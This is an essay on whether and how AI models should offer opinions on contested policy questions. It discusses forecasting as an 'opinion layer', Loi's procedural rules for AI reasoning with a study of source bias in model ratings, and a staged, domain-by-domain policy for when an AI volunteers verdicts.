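In July 2026, Alexander suggested on Astral Codex Ten that forecasts could become the "opinion layer" of AI. Someone who asks how to vote would hear what the country would probably look like under a President Vance and under a President Newsom, and would then decide which they preferred. Someone who asks whether to marry their partner might hear that there is an 85% chance of divorce within five years. Alexander thinks AI companies are mostly right to keep their models from telling people what to believe or how to vote, but he is disappointed that people are handing over more and more of their thinking to AI and getting no views from it on the controversial questions where better thinking could matter most.

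The proposal leaves the value judgment to the user. If developers are accused of spreading their own opinions, they can also point out that the AI's method has predicted events better than the alternatives. Alexander fears that without such a standard, AI's opinions will be those of tech companies, of governments that regulate them, or of a mob that punishes unpopular answers.

People rarely ask for voting advice at present. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 0.01% of US conversations on its consumer app included a request for advice on whom or what to vote for, while 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues. Forecasts would therefore be useful mostly for ordinary policy questions, such as those about the minimum wage.

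Some of those questions never resolve, and it isn't always obvious in advance which ones. Alexander asked how likely it was that the rate of colds in the US would halve by 2040. One AI system's estimate was 7%, another's was 8.8%, and a human superforecaster's was 5–10%. One of the AI forecasts included the caveat that the US doesn't routinely count colds across the population, so even in 2040 it may be impossible to show whether the rate has halved. This problem is easy to miss because the question has a deadline and looks easy to score.

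Only half of a minimum-wage forecast can ever be tested. Suppose an AI predicts that a town will have 980 low-wage jobs if the wage rises and 1,000 if it doesn't. The wage rises, and official statistics show exactly 980 jobs, as predicted. But if the town would have had 980 jobs anyway, the rise eliminated none, and the AI was wrong about its effect on jobs, which was all the voters wanted to know.

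Alexander suggests that users ask the AI to forecast the causal effect, even though nobody can grade the answer afterward. This answers the right question, but it gives up the proposal's main advantage, because a record of successful predictions no longer directly supports the answer.

Someone also has to choose which outcomes to forecast. Alexander imagines that a recession under one candidate and a boom under the other might decide a person's vote, but another voter may care more about abortion or the risk of war. A minimum wage rise will look bad if an AI forecasts only job losses and good if it forecasts only pay, even if every number is accurate. The time frame matters too, since restaurants may take years to close or replace cashiers with machines.

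Users could name the outcomes they care about, but many won't know what to ask. An AI could instead forecast five outcomes chosen by supporters of the wage rise and five chosen by opponents. That would take most of the choice of outcomes away from the developer. It wouldn't help with things no one measures, such as whether workers feel freer to stand up to a bad boss, and people might come to give these less weight because they have no numbers for them.

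### Rules for reasoning instead of required conclusions

In *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026), the philosopher Michele Loi argues for rules about how AI systems form and express beliefs, rather than a government or company list of conclusions they must state on disputed questions. Loi contrasts a "Platonic" constitution, which assumes a privileged standpoint from which someone can certify correct reasoning, with a "Liberal" one, which sets procedures that people who share the goal of inquiring together could not reasonably reject.

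Loi tested how language models treat sources in a preregistered study with 2,976 ratings. The models rated the strength of short policy arguments that Loi attributed to different organizations. GPT-6 Sol gave a national-security argument about AI policy an average rating of 0.359 when it was attributed to the anti-war group CODEPINK and 0.639 when the same text was attributed to College Republicans. For a civil-rights argument, the averages were almost the same, 0.742 and 0.721. One explanation is that the model rated the national-security argument as weaker because CODEPINK seemed an unlikely source for it.

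Loi still wants models to consider sources, but to assess separately how good the argument is, how credible the source is, and whether the source really made the argument. If the left-leaning Economic Policy Institute reported large job losses from a wage rise, the finding would deserve extra attention because it would go against what the institute usually argues. A model would be wrong to mark the report down as out of character unless it had reason to think the report was fake. These assessments matter even for a balanced answer, since an AI has to judge studies before deciding how much room to give them.

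Loi's eight principles include transparency about reasons, fair representation of disagreement, and calibration. Calibration rules out excessive hedging as well as overconfidence, because people need guidance they can use. So procedural rules like these don't necessarily favor neutrality. A verdict could satisfy all three principles if it came with a probability, its reasons and the strongest objection.

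A rule that an AI must show its reasons and state its confidence would still make sense if the AI surpassed human experts, whereas a list of approved conclusions would force it to repeat their mistakes. Political opponents may also find it easier to agree on such a rule, because they can't be sure in advance which side it will help.

Loi accepts, however, that two systems could follow the same procedural rules and reach different judgments. That is reasonable when the evidence is ambiguous, but if one AI concludes that a law eliminated 4% of low-wage jobs and another concludes that it eliminated none, at least one is wrong. The rules help people see where the two systems disagree, but people still need track records or further research to decide which to believe.

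### A policy that changes domain by domain

The strongest policy between permanent neutrality and verdicts on everything would let an AI say more in each domain as evidence of its reliability there accumulates. The developer would publish the required test results in advance, and each stage would also require passing the earlier ones:

| What tests in the domain have shown | What the AI gives by default |
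|---|---|
| Specialists on both sides accept its summaries of the evidence | A balanced answer |
| It reports expert opinion accurately | Expert opinion as well |
| Its probabilities are calibrated on questions that have resolved | Its own probability as well |
| It is right more often than people who read balanced answers | A verdict with reasons and the strongest objection |
| It is usually right when it disagrees with the experts | A verdict even where it departs from expert opinion |

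The stages would apply only to what the AI volunteers. To avoid withholding answers, the AI would give its view at any stage to a user who directly asked for it, and would state plainly how well tests support that view. If later results were poor, the AI would drop to an earlier stage. A new model would have to qualify again, because it might not share its predecessor's strengths.

One reply could contain claims from different stages. An AI with a good record of forecasting employment could volunteer a probability that California will have more restaurant workers in December 2027 than it has now. It could add that economists disagree about how much of any change the minimum wage would explain, and that its own estimate of that share is untested. The policy therefore works better if it applies to individual claims rather than whole topics.

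Reaching the third stage would take a lot of evidence. If a perfectly calibrated AI gives each of 100 claims an 80% chance of being true, the number that prove true could easily be anywhere from 72 to 88 through luck alone. A test of that size would expose an AI for which only 60% of such claims were true, but it would often miss one for which 75% were true. With 1,000 claims, the range narrows to about 775 to 825.

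Critics could say that an AI following this policy would give verdicts mainly where people need them least, since disputes tend to last longest where tests are hardest. They would be partly right. For decades, an AI might volunteer nothing beyond expert opinion on the effects of minimum wages. But users could still ask for its estimate, and tests on disputes that have since been settled could let some contested domains qualify sooner.

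### Who decides that a domain has qualified?

The main objection to the policy is that somebody has to make this decision, and every candidate has a stake in it. A developer could qualify its AI early to impress customers, or never qualify it on subjects where a verdict would drive them away. A government could approve the domains in which it liked the AI's answers. Human experts would be judging a rival. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues worried in 2021 that political interests could capture the bodies that evaluate AI truthfulness, leading to censorship and propaganda.

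Neutrality also requires similar decisions. To follow the constitution, Claude has to judge where empirical consensus is lacking, and OpenAI's models have to judge which questions have no valid opposing view. Companies shape these judgments in training, and users rarely see how. The objection therefore counts against the domain-by-domain policy only if that policy's decisions are harder to make fairly than the ones neutrality requires. They are harder in one respect, because showing that an AI outperforms experts takes years of results, while a survey can show whether experts agree.

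If the developer fixes the rules in advance, an outside tester mostly has to count how often the AI was right. For example, if an AI disagreed with experts on 60 questions that later events settled, and it was right on 41, a Republican and a Democrat who disagree about the minimum wage could both verify that count. They could do so without believing that the tester knows more economics than they do.

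Counting can't settle how broadly to define a domain, and Lange's rule for deference has the same problem. The safest rule is to define each domain narrowly unless both sides agreed to a broader one before seeing the results. This would delay some correct verdicts, and a side that expected to lose could delay them further by refusing a broader domain.

Developers could also publish the counts and let users set their own thresholds. One person might want the AI's unprompted opinion once it had been right in 15 of 20 disagreements with the experts, and another only after 150 of 200. But many people never change a default setting, so whoever chose the default would still decide what they see. Rival companies could choose different defaults and publish results from the same independent tests, so users could at least see what record each company considered good enough.
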